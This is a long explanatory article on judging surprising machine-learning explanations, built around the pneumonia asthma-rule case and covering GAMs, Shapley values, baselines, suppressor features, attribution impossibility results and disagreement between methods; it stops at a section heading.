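# Surprising Model Explanations: How to Tell a Real Pattern from an Artefact

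## What makes a model's explanation surprising, and what might it be showing?

A machine-learning model is a rule, worked out by a computer from past examples, that turns inputs into a prediction. The rule can involve so many numbers that nobody can follow it by reading it. Researchers have therefore built tools that report which inputs a prediction depends on, and people who build or oversee models use these reports to check that a model works for sensible reasons. Sometimes a report contains something nobody expected, such as a medical model that seems to treat an illness as protective, or an image model that seems to rely on the scenery behind the animal it should recognise. The surprise may point to a discovery about the world, but it may equally come from an oddity in the records, a quirk of one model, or the reporting tool itself. A much-retold case about pneumonia shows how hard these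 possibilities are to tell apart, even for people who know the data well.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a research group in Pittsburgh wanted to find out which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper than hospital care and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the group's data, which came from 14,199 adults with pneumonia, all inpatients at 78 hospitals in 23 American states in 1987 and 1988. Clinical experts picked 46 variables they thought might be related to survival, including age, existing illnesses such as asthma and cancer, vital signs, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. About 11% of the patients died in hospital within 60 days, which was the outcome to be predicted. The group trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients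 and tested them on the other 4,352.

One of the eight was a program that produced if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give an example: if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk. Rich Caruana was a member of the group and then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that one night the program produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The rule stood out because anyone could read it and doubt it without medical training. The group raised it with the project's doctors at the next meeting.

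The doctors regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but after some thought they said the rule probably described a true pattern in the records. Hospitals would have admitted most pneumonia patients with asthma at once, perhaps straight to intensive care. People with asthma also watch their breathing and tend to seek help early. Prompt, aggressive care could have lowered their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients.

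In the paper that made the case famous, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) state as fact that asthma patients usually went directly to intensive care and that this care lowered their risk. Their only evidence is the doctors' judgement, which Caruana reported two years later with a "probably" at almost every step. None of the 46 variables records a treatment or a stay in intensive care, so nobody could have used them to compare asthma patients who received intensive care with those who did not. Some later papers are more cautious. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) calls the doctors' account the likely cause, and *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a pneumonia model with the same asthma pattern, says only that it could be the reason.

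Studies of other groups of patients do little to confirm or refute the doctors' account, because none tests whether faster treatment explains the pneumonia records. The meta-analysis *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* reports that among people in hospital with COVID-19 in Spain, the odds of dying were about a quarter lower for those with asthma. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers 2,469 people with severe sepsis. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. All of them were already in intensive care, so admission to intensive care cannot explain that gap by itself, though earlier arrival might. A national cohort study, *Additive effects of coexisting respiratory comorbidities on overall or respiratory mortality*, seems to show the opposite, with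 people who had both asthma and pneumonia dying at 1.56 times the rate of a control group without asthma. But the control group was not made up of pneumonia patients, so the figure combines the harm of pneumonia with any added by asthma.

Why would the rule have been dangerous, if it was right about the patients in the records? The project wanted to send low-risk patients home. A model that scored asthma patients as low-risk would have recommended taking away the very care that, on the doctors' account, was keeping them alive. Two different probabilities are in play:

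P(death, given the patient's findings and the usual hospital care)

P(death, given the patient's findings and treatment at home)

A model trained on inpatient records can learn only the risk of death in hospital, but the decision about admission also depends on the risk of death at home. Cooper and colleagues stated their assumption that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. Ambrosino and colleagues had listed the same assumption among the limitations of their study two years earlier. It is likely to fail for asthma, because doctors know asthma is a danger sign and treat patients who have it differently. A trial that sent patients home or to hospital at random would have settled the matter, but Cooper and colleagues rightly call such a trial unethical.

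More cautious training would not have helped either. Ambrosino and colleagues penalised a wrong verdict of "low risk" up to 80 times as heavily as a wrong verdict of "high risk". But that penalty is based on recorded deaths, so if few asthma patients died in the records, a rule that called them low-risk would incur little of it.

*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) concludes that the model's output didn't answer its users' question, which was what would happen if they sent this patient home. Caruana makes a compatible point with the example of an insurer, which should keep the asthma pattern if it wants to forecast deaths under current practice, since the pattern makes the forecast more accurate. A hospital deciding whom to admit should not use the pattern.

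The group's most accurate models were neural networks, which combine all the inputs through layers of weighted sums that no one can read as rules. Because the rule program had picked up the asthma pattern, the group reasonably inferred that the neural networks had almost certainly picked it up too. They could have repaired that fault, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, but they chose the simpler logistic regression because they could not know what else might need repair. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the network's output might favour sending them home.

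The worry was justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a model that was both accurate and readable. They found the asthma pattern again, along with two others that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care, and they recommended further investigation before anyone edited the model.

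### Readable models, and scores for the rest

The newer model was a generalized additive model, or GAM. It is a glass-box model, meaning one simple enough for people to read its learned rules directly. Its basic form is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, and the left-hand side is its log odds, a scale on which contributions add up. β₀ is a starting value shared by all patients, and each f is a curve for one feature, such as age. Apart from β₀ and these curves, the model contains only ten terms for pairs of features. A reader can print and inspect the curves.

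A death rate of 10% corresponds to log odds of about −2.2. Being 86 years old adds 0.35 in the pneumonia model, which raises an otherwise average patient's risk from 10% to between 13% and 14%. The asthma "curve" has only two points, yes and no, and the yes point lies below zero, so asthma lowers the predicted risk. Anyone who thinks this is unsafe can delete the term or redraw it by hand. *Interpretability, Then What?* moves asthma patients up to average risk and calls the edit conservative, since one could argue for a higher risk than average. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* objects that patching the asthma term leaves in place a model built for the wrong question. The objection seems right, but people noticed the wrong question because they could read the asthma term.

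On this task, the readable model was no less accurate than the others. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor. The GAM with pair terms reached 0.86, against 0.85 for random forests (a method that averages many decision trees) and 0.84 for logistic regression.

Many models in use are not glass boxes, so people rely on post hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after training and which may misdescribe the model. The most common kind is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. In a GAM, you can read these scores directly from the model, since the score for age is the height of the age curve. For a neural network, someone has to define what "contributed" means before the scores can be calculated.

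The most widely discussed definition comes from game theory. In the early 1950s Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way to divide the winnings of a team among players who contribute unequally, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee brought the idea into the explanation of model predictions in 2017. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes the Shapley value of a feature as its average impact on a prediction. The full formula shows what the average runs over. Let n be the number of features, and let v(S) be the prediction when the model has only the features in the set S, with the tool filling in the others from reference data and averaging the results. The Shapley value of feature i is

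φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S.

Suppose the features are revealed to the model one at a time, and we record how far the prediction moves when feature i appears. The formula gives the average of that movement over every possible order. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

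Suppose, for example, that a model predicts a 10% risk of death with no information about a patient, 16% given only that the patient is old, 8% given only that the patient has asthma, and 12% given both. Adding age first raises the prediction by 6 points, and adding asthma then lowers it by 4. Adding asthma first lowers the prediction by 2 points, and adding age then raises it by 4. Averaged over the two orders, age contributes +5 points and asthma −3. These add up to +2, the gap between the starting point of 10% and the final prediction of 12%.

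That is no accident of the numbers chosen. In any single order the prediction travels step by step from v(∅), where the model knows no features, to v(N), where it knows all of them. The steps must add up to the whole distance, and averaging over orders leaves the total alone. Hence

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = v(N) − v(∅)

or, in plain terms, the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline. The baseline is the reference input or data against which an attribution measures everything else. A score of −3 for asthma therefore means three points lower than some reference, and a different reference can give a different score.

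For a GAM without pair terms, the order in which features are added makes no difference on the log-odds scale. If the tool fills in missing features from the whole training set, the Shapley value of asthma equals the asthma score that the model displays. For other models, with 46 features, the sum for a single feature runs over 2⁴⁵ sets, or about 35 trillion, so practical tools use sampling or shortcuts that suit particular kinds of model.

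Three other families of methods are common. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to those predictions, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Gradient methods calculate how fast the output changes as each input, such as a pixel in an image, changes slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with a neural network's output value and passes it back one layer at a time, splitting it among the units that contributed at each step, until every input has a share.

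These methods answer somewhat different questions, and each can go wrong in its own way. The Pittsburgh group saw the asthma rule printed out, so they at least knew that the model contained it. Someone who sees the same pattern in an attribution chart for a neural network can't be as sure that the network contains it.

### Following a rule and making sense of it

The doctors could follow the asthma rule at a glance but had to think before they could make sense of it. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), legal scholar Andrew Selbst and computer scientist Solon Barocas examine this gap between following a rule and making sense of it. They set aside two common complaints about automated decisions, that companies keep their systems secret and that outsiders lack the training to understand them, because both apply equally to decisions that involve no machine learning. They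 argue that two other properties do set machine learning apart.

A model is inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that a person cannot follow them. In practice, a person can follow a model if they can run it in their head, at least roughly, and say what it would predict for a new case. It helps if the output changes at a steady rate as an input changes, always moves in the same direction, and makes no sudden jumps. Having few variables helps most, since people cannot picture more than three dimensions.

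A model is nonintuitive when a person can understand it but cannot give a sensible reason why the relationship it describes should hold. In a real example that the law professor Pauline Kim discusses, a company found that employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. The pattern is easy to understand, but the reason for it is not obvious. An executive at the company suggested that such people are informed consumers who make active choices. Kim allows that the pattern might be a coincidence.

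Selbst and Barocas distinguish "nonintuitive" results from unintuitive and counterintuitive ones. An unintuitive result is one that people would not expect but easily understand once somebody explains it. A counterintuitive result is the opposite of what they expect. A nonintuitive result is one that people cannot assess by intuition at all. The asthma rule was counterintuitive when the program printed it, since the doctors held that asthma makes pneumonia worse. By the end of the meeting it had become unintuitive, because they had an explanation that satisfied them. The article's example of a nonintuitive result is a variation on the same case, in which the hospital's model ties survival to a history of skin cancer. Asthma and pneumonia both affect breathing, so a doctor can begin to look for an explanation there. Even an expert would have no obvious explanation for the skin cancer link,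 but Selbst and Barocas say it would be wrong to dismiss the pattern as an artefact for that reason alone.

This matters because people value machine learning partly for its ability to find relationships that defy intuition. If users throw out every pattern that makes no sense to them, the model can only confirm what they already believed. Keeping every pattern that is accurate on past data is no better, because the asthma rule was accurate on past data. Selbst and Barocas observe that writers on the subject tend to handle doubtful cases with opposite defaults. Technical researchers remove relationships that are plainly wrong and keep those that are merely strange. Some legal scholars worry that a strange variable may be a proxy for race or sex, so they would presume against any relationship nobody can explain. Selbst and Barocas find neither default satisfactory and look instead to records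 of how and why the developers built the model as they did.

Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, who created LIME, used it on an image model that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies, and found that the model relied on snow in the background. This explanation is easy to accept because wolves live where there is snow. But Selbst and Barocas admit in a footnote that, while writing about the example, they disagreed over which animal had been in the snow and had to look it up. The story would have been just as convincing with the huskies in the snow, and that may be the example's more lasting lesson.

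The same caution applies to the doctors in Pittsburgh. They were experts, and they produced a good explanation of a surprising fact within one meeting, so it deserves some weight. But experts can produce similar explanations for a great many facts, including false ones. Whether a pattern counts as counterintuitive or nonintuitive depends on what the people looking at it know, not on whether it is real.

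### Four places where a pattern can be true or false

Calling a reported pattern "real" can involve claims at up to four levels, and the claim at one level can be true even if the claim at the next is false.

- Method: the pattern reflects something the model learned. If the explanation method would have produced it regardless, it is a method artefact.
- Model: the model's predictions do depend on the feature in the way the explanation describes. The degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes is its faithfulness.
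- Data: the relationship exists in the records, beyond the accidents of one particular sample.
- World: the relationship holds outside the records, in the sense and under the conditions that matter to the person who wants to use it.

The rule program printed its own rules and the GAM displays its own curves, so no separate explanation tool could have introduced the asthma pattern. Three models learned it, since the logistic regression also gave asthma a negative weight. We can only guess that the neural networks learned it too. Three quite different learning methods found the same relationship, which is decent evidence that it was in the data.

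Asthma may well have lowered these patients' risk indirectly, by prompting doctors to treat them sooner and more aggressively. That does not mean asthma protects the body against pneumonia, and doctors believe it does not. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) states that, in reality, patients with asthma have the higher risk of death. Selbst and Barocas write that the model's result was obviously wrong to anyone with a passing knowledge of the two illnesses, but this confuses the pattern in the records with the effect of the disease. The result correctly described who died in those 78 hospitals, and checking the model's accuracy on more patients from the same records would have kept confirming it.

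Other oddities in the same GAM have different sources. Its curve for heart rate is almost flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, which suggests that a slow pulse carries about the same risk as a fast one. Caruana and colleagues found that the data contained no patient with a recorded heart rate in that range. The database used a zero for any value that was normal or missing, and 91% of patients had a zero. The flat stretch therefore describes only the model, which drew a line across a region where it had no data. The risk curve for age dips after 100. Very few patients in the records were that old, and Caruana and colleagues tentatively attribute the dip to overfitting, where a model picks up chance patterns in a small sample.

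The age curve also has two small jumps, at 67 and at 86. The one at 67 may be real, since many Americans at the time retired at about 65, and retirement could have changed their activity, their health insurance and their readiness to see a doctor. The one at 86 is harder to explain. Doctors may, knowingly or not, treat patients over 85 differently, in which case the jump is real but reflects medical practice more than ageing. Or it may be an artefact of the model, because the margins of error are wider at that age. Caruana and colleagues suggest training the model again on a different sample of patients to see whether the jump comes back.

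## Why can an attribution mislead about the model?

When Caruana and colleagues tried to explain the jump in risk at age 86, they could see the whole age curve. A feature attribution for a neural network gives only a list of scores, from which the reader must infer what the network does. That inference can fail even if the software has no bugs. Often the score correctly measures something slightly different from what the reader had in mind, and a few calculations small enough to do by hand show the difference.

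### Features that move together

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value, perhaps because a database stores one fact under two names. Both are +1 in half the records and −1 in the other half. A model uses only x₁, so f = x₁. How much did each feature contribute to the prediction for a record where both are +1?

To calculate v(S) in the Shapley formula, a tool has to fill in the features outside S. There are two common ways to do this. The interventional version draws the missing features from the whole data set, whatever the known values are. If only x₂ = +1 is known, x₁ is still drawn as +1 or −1 with equal chance, so the average prediction is 0. The conditional version draws only from records that match the known features. Every record with x₂ = +1 also has x₁ = +1, so the average prediction is 1.

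| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v(no features) | 0 | 0 |
| v(x₁ only) | 1 | 1 |
| v(x₂ only) | 0 | 1 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 |
| Score of x₁ | 1 | ½ |
| Score of x₂ | 0 | ½ |

In the conditional column, x₂ raises the prediction by 1 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second. The average is ½, so x₂ gets half the credit even though the model does not use it.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use nearly the same example to argue that the conditional version is a mistake. A program's inputs cause its output, however the real-world things they describe are causally related. The contribution of x₂ should therefore be measured by setting x₂ by hand and leaving the other inputs alone, which in this example does not change the output. Lundberg and Lee had defined their scores by the conditional version and used the interventional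 one only as a convenient approximation. By this argument, the interventional version was the correct one, and attempts to improve it made it worse.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on what the user wants to know. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's features to their average values one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the other ranking. An applicant who wants to know what the bank's model responds to needs the interventional ranking.

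The conditional version did better in their other experiment. They took gene measurements from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response from those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a kind of linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it gave credit to informative genes that the model had left out. A biologist deciding which genes to test next would want to see those genes too, since the model's selection from a correlated group is arbitrary.

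So conditional scores describe what the features reveal about the prediction, while interventional scores describe how the model uses them. A reader who confuses the two may be surprised by a feature the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 Americans. When they added body mass index to the features to be explained, the conditional version gave it importance, although the model had never received it. They suggest this could help detect bias, since a model can rely on a sensitive feature through its correlates even after the feature is removed, but they acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find such correlates. The interventional version is better for checking whether the model uses a surprising feature, though it has a drawback of its own.

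### Inputs that never occur

To find v(x₂ only), the interventional version has to run the model on x₁ = −1 and x₂ = +1, a combination that no record contains. Consider a second model:

g = x₁ + 5(x₁ − x₂) = 6x₁ − 5x₂

The bracket is zero in every record, so f and g make identical predictions, and no test of accuracy on such data could distinguish them. Yet for the record where both features are +1, the interventional scores are 1 and 0 for f, and 6 and −5 for g. The conditional scores are ½ and ½ for both models.

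The −5 does describe g, whose output falls when x₂ alone increases. But nothing in the training data led g to behave that way, and another round of training might have produced a different number. It would be a mistake to read the −5 as something the model learned from the data.

*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the same problem with a two-feature classifier. The data determine only part of the boundary between the two classes, and the rest depends on accidents such as the network's random starting weights. Replacing one feature with zeros moves half the points across the part that the data don't determine, so accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. The replaced feature then looks essential to the classification, even though the zeros caused the drop.

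Some researchers avoid this by retraining the model on inputs with features removed, so that such inputs no longer differ from its training data. But retraining can create its own artefact. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a retrained image model reached 72% accuracy from a single pixel in an irrelevant part of the picture. The program that chose the pixel had been trained together with the model, and the position it chose encoded the answer.

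*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both versions of the Shapley value have serious faults. The interventional version evaluates the model on inputs outside its data, while the conditional version requires a model of how all the features relate to each other, which can be wrong. When features are strongly correlated, there may be no single correct way to divide credit among them.

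### A feature that only cancels noise

Imagine a model that estimates people's body weight from a scale they step on fully dressed. Measure everything as a difference from the average, and let y be the person's weight and n the weight of their clothes. The scale shows x₁ = y + n, and the model also has the weight of the clothes, x₂ = n. The best model subtracts one from the other:

f = x₁ − x₂ = y

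Suppose someone is 1 kg heavier than average and wears clothes 2 kg heavier than average, so x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2. Chen and colleagues show that in a linear model, a feature's interventional score is its coefficient times its distance from the mean. The scores are 3 for the scale and −2 for the clothes, which add up to the correct answer of 1.

If heavy and light people dress alike, the weight of the clothes alone doesn't help predict the weight of the person, yet it has a large negative score. A feature like this is called a suppressor. It carries no information about the outcome but helps the model remove noise from another feature.

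The score is accurate about the model, which does use x₂ and without it would have to guess how much of the 3 kg was clothing. A reader goes wrong by treating the importance of x₂ as information about the outcome and concluding that people in heavy clothes tend to be light. Switching to the conditional version shrinks the score but doesn't remove it. If y and n follow normal distributions with the same spread, the conditional scores are 1.25 and −0.25.

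Suppressors are likely to surprise experts, who will rightly see no link between the feature and the outcome. In a hospital model, a suppressor might be the code for the machine that ran a blood test, if some machines read higher than others. A doctor who checked would find no correlation between machine and survival, and might wrongly conclude that the explanation tool had invented the pattern.

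### The reference point

Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a score, even when the model and the input stay the same. Suppose a lending model adds one point for every $1,000 of income, and an applicant earns $50,000. If the baseline is the average income of all applicants, $40,000, the applicant's income contributes +10 points. If the baseline is the average for successful applicants, $60,000, it contributes −10. With a reference group that averages $50,000, it contributes nothing.

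Janzing and colleagues defend this behaviour, arguing that a score of zero is reasonable because a feature at its average value does not help to explain why a prediction differs from the average prediction. But it is a mistake to read the zero as evidence that the model ignores income.

The choice of baseline is easier to overlook with images. Integrated gradients, a common method, moves in a straight line from a baseline image to the actual one, averages the gradient for each pixel along the way, and multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's values in the two images. The baseline is often an entirely black image. If a pixel is also black in the actual image, the difference is zero, so the pixel scores zero even if the model relies on it being black. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also warns that a relevant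 feature can become irrelevant under another baseline.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list several common baselines, including zeros, averages, samples from the training data and blurred images. They argue that a score is meaningful only relative to such choices, and that researchers should publish them with the scores. Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether a surprising sign comes from the model or from an unusual baseline.

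### Random samples

KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for any kind of model, usually tries only a random sample of feature sets, and LIME makes randomly altered copies of the input. So both can give slightly different scores on every run.

For the patient above, age added 6 points to the predicted risk if it came first and 4 if it came second. The true score is 5, but a tool that drew one order at random would report 6 or 4. The typical error is 1 point for one draw and 1/√m points for the average of m draws. After 100 draws, it is 0.1 points. KernelSHAP instead draws sets of features and fits a weighted regression to the results, but its error shrinks in much the same way. A score smaller than this error can change sign from one run to the next.

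The size of the problem varies by tool. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found that SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's family of Shapley methods, was more stable than LIME on synthetic data. TreeSHAP, the SHAP method for models made of decision trees, needs no random sampling. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that ten runs of TreeSHAP on the same input gave identical scores.

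LIME's explanations also vary with the size of the neighbourhood from which it takes the altered copies, and more sampling does not remove this variation. Suppose a model outputs 1 when x is above zero and 0 otherwise, and LIME explains its prediction at x = 0.5. If the copies are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, they all get the same prediction and the fitted slope is 0. If they are spread evenly between −0.5 and 1.5, the slope is about 0.56.

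### What a score cannot guarantee

Suppose the sampling error is negligible and the tool's settings are public. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines how far a reader could then use a score to answer two practical questions about a single case. The first is whether the output would rise or fall if a feature went up a little, which a rejected loan applicant needs to know. The second is whether the output would respond to the feature at all, which someone needs to know if they are worried that a model relies on the watermark on an X-ray.

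Their theorem covers attribution methods that satisfy two axioms:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients satisfies both under mild conditions, and so does SHAP in its interventional version.

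The theorem also requires the feature to vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline to include some values outside the small interval the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough that, for any behaviour inside the interval, it contains models that behave that way there and follow straight lines of any slope outside. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

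A single feature is enough to show why the theorem holds. Suppose the case is x = 0 and the baseline is x = 2. By completeness, the score is f(0) − f(2). Model A rises with slope 1 between −0.5 and 0.5, then bends down to reach zero at x = 2. Model B falls with slope 1 over the same interval, then bends up to reach zero at x = 2. Both models also output zero at x = 0, so both get a score of zero, even though one rises near the case and the other falls. If we change either curve beyond x = 0.5 so that it reaches −5 at x = 2, its score becomes 5 but its behaviour near the case stays the same, so any local behaviour can go with any score. Linearity lets us extend the argument to many features by adding up one such curve per feature.

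Now imagine a user who looks at the scores and decides between "rises" and "falls" by some rule. Let specificity be the chance that the rule gives "rises" when the output does rise, and sensitivity the chance that it gives "falls" when the output falls, each for the worst-case model in the class. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A perfect rule would reach 2. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, and always answering "falls" gives 0 + 1. Here, "no better than random guessing" means that no rule based on the scores alone is guaranteed a higher total, across all the models in the class, than a rule that ignores the scores. It does not mean that a practitioner with one particular network will be wrong half the time.

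Several common inferences from a score are therefore not guaranteed to hold: that raising a feature with a positive score raises the output, that the output is insensitive to a feature with a zero score, and that two models with different scores behave differently near the case. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that used Shapley values close to zero to conclude that certain eligibility rules had no effect on survival. That conclusion may be true, but the scores could not establish it.

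Worst cases can be rare, so the researchers also looked at averages. One result covers a family of very simple models that includes f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with a baseline that has a mean of zero and an average square between ½ and 1, the score has the wrong sign whenever a lies between ½ and 2, which happens about 29% of the time.

They then trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and found the true local behaviour by changing one feature at a time. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method performed at about chance level.

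The theorem has limits. For a linear model, most attribution methods recover the behaviour correctly, and for any model the gradient by definition gives the effect of a vanishingly small change. The theorem does not cover LIME or plain gradients, because they do not satisfy its axioms. A similar result is expected for the conditional version of SHAP but has not been proved. The theorem also does not cover yes-or-no features such as asthma, which have no values in between. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both axioms, and the theorem concerns what their scores still fail to reveal. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

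The models in the proof are sums of one-feature curves, like a GAM without pair terms. A reader who could see the curve would know whether it rises or falls at a given point, but the score gives only the curve's height there relative to its average. The missing slope, more than any complexity in the model, is why the reader can't tell the direction from the score.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know, then testing the model directly by changing the feature and recording the output. They also give a formula for the number of queries needed. Suppose that the output never moves by more than the input does, and that you want to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by 1%. For one feature, five random queries would detect such a response at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features changed together, the researchers estimate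 that a detection rate above 90% would take roughly 20,000 queries. Because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, the method is better for testing a specific suspicion than for searching for anything odd.

### When methods disagree

People rarely rely on one explanation method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Almost always, 22 of them used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They minded when methods gave different top features, a different order or opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since nearly all of them knew that LIME and SHAP scores are on different scales. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation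 and against refusing it in another.

The researchers then measured disagreement among six methods. A neural network used seven features to classify criminal defendants as high or low risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants. On a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words.

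Sampling noise was not the main reason, because the researchers had increased the number of samples until the scores settled. The test on defendants used seven features, which give only 128 sets to try, so they could compute the Shapley values exactly.

On images, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of each picture, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, scored single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001. How much two methods disagree therefore depends partly on what they use as a feature.

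Krishna and colleagues studied how people choose between conflicting methods by showing pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners. The participants picked KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and a gradient method in as few as 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched intuition. Someone who chooses by intuition will drop a surprising pattern whenever another method fails to show it, and keep an expected one on equally mixed evidence.

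Fourteen of the participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb to resolve the conflicts, five had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. The first two groups, 12 of the 14 people, are the paper's widely repeated 86% who rely on arbitrary rules or do not know what to do.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces some of the conflicts to how methods handle correlated features and interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose a model contains the term 3x₁x₂, and x₂ is +1 or −1 with equal chance. A method that scores x₁ by itself gives zero, because the two cases cancel out. A method that scores x₁ with all the other features present gives 3x₁x₂. If you split the data by the value of x₂, both methods give 3x₁ where x₂ is +1 and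 −3x₁ where x₂ is −1. A conflict of this kind is useful because it shows where one number per feature cannot express what the model does.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, shows that the problem persists. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but they ranked those eight no more similarly than chance might produce with so few features. LIME's top feature, whether the borrower owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

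Attributions can also conflict because they explain different models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same case. In 77% of the pairs, the models differed on at least one of their top three features. When two charts conflict, it helps to check that they explain the same model before blaming the method.

Attribution methods can agree because they calculate similar things, so agreement is weaker evidence of a robust explanation than it looks. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement between TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, and disagreement as a reason to look more closely. The advice about disagreement is sound, but TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both compute Shapley values, so they should match if they use the same baseline. Krishna and colleagues' tests of gradient methods on tabular data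 show the same effect. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients. Integrated gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, a step integrated gradients also includes when its baseline is zero. Methods from different pairs agreed poorly.

Developers can even manufacture agreement between explanation methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives them a way to adjust the amount of disagreement when they train a model. This may make the model easier to explain, but the agreement then reflects the training objective and is no longer an independent check.

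Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they could go wrong in different ways, because the result is then less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. Even then, it supports only a claim about the model. In the scale example, the clothes score −2 under both interventional Shapley values and integrated gradients with a zero baseline. The gradient is −1, and LIME's coefficient would be close to that. All four methods correctly show that the model subtracts the weight of the clothes, but their agreement is not evidence that people in heavy clothes are light.

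## How do explanation methods fare when the right answer is known?

An attribution for the scale example is easy to check because the model is a single subtraction. Nobody can write down what a large neural network does that simply, so if a method indicates that an image model relies on an odd corner of a photograph, there is usually no known answer to check it against. Researchers therefore build cases where they know the answer in advance. They plant a signal in the training data, such as a logo that appears mostly on pictures of dogs, and train a model. They confirm that the model relies on the logo, and then see whether the explanation method highlights it. A good study also runs the method on a model that does not rely on the logo, because a method that highlights it in both models can't be used to identify which one has the problem.

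It is difficult to confirm which features a trained network relies on. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both meant to determine the label. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training data but used only the objects at the edge. A method that highlighted only those objects would have described the network correctly, but it would have been marked wrong because the experimenters' answer key also included the centre. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights of their test networks by hand, although a method's results on hand-built networks may not carry over to trained ones. Most researchers keep the trained networks and find another way to confirm which features those networks use.

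### The watermark on the horse photographs

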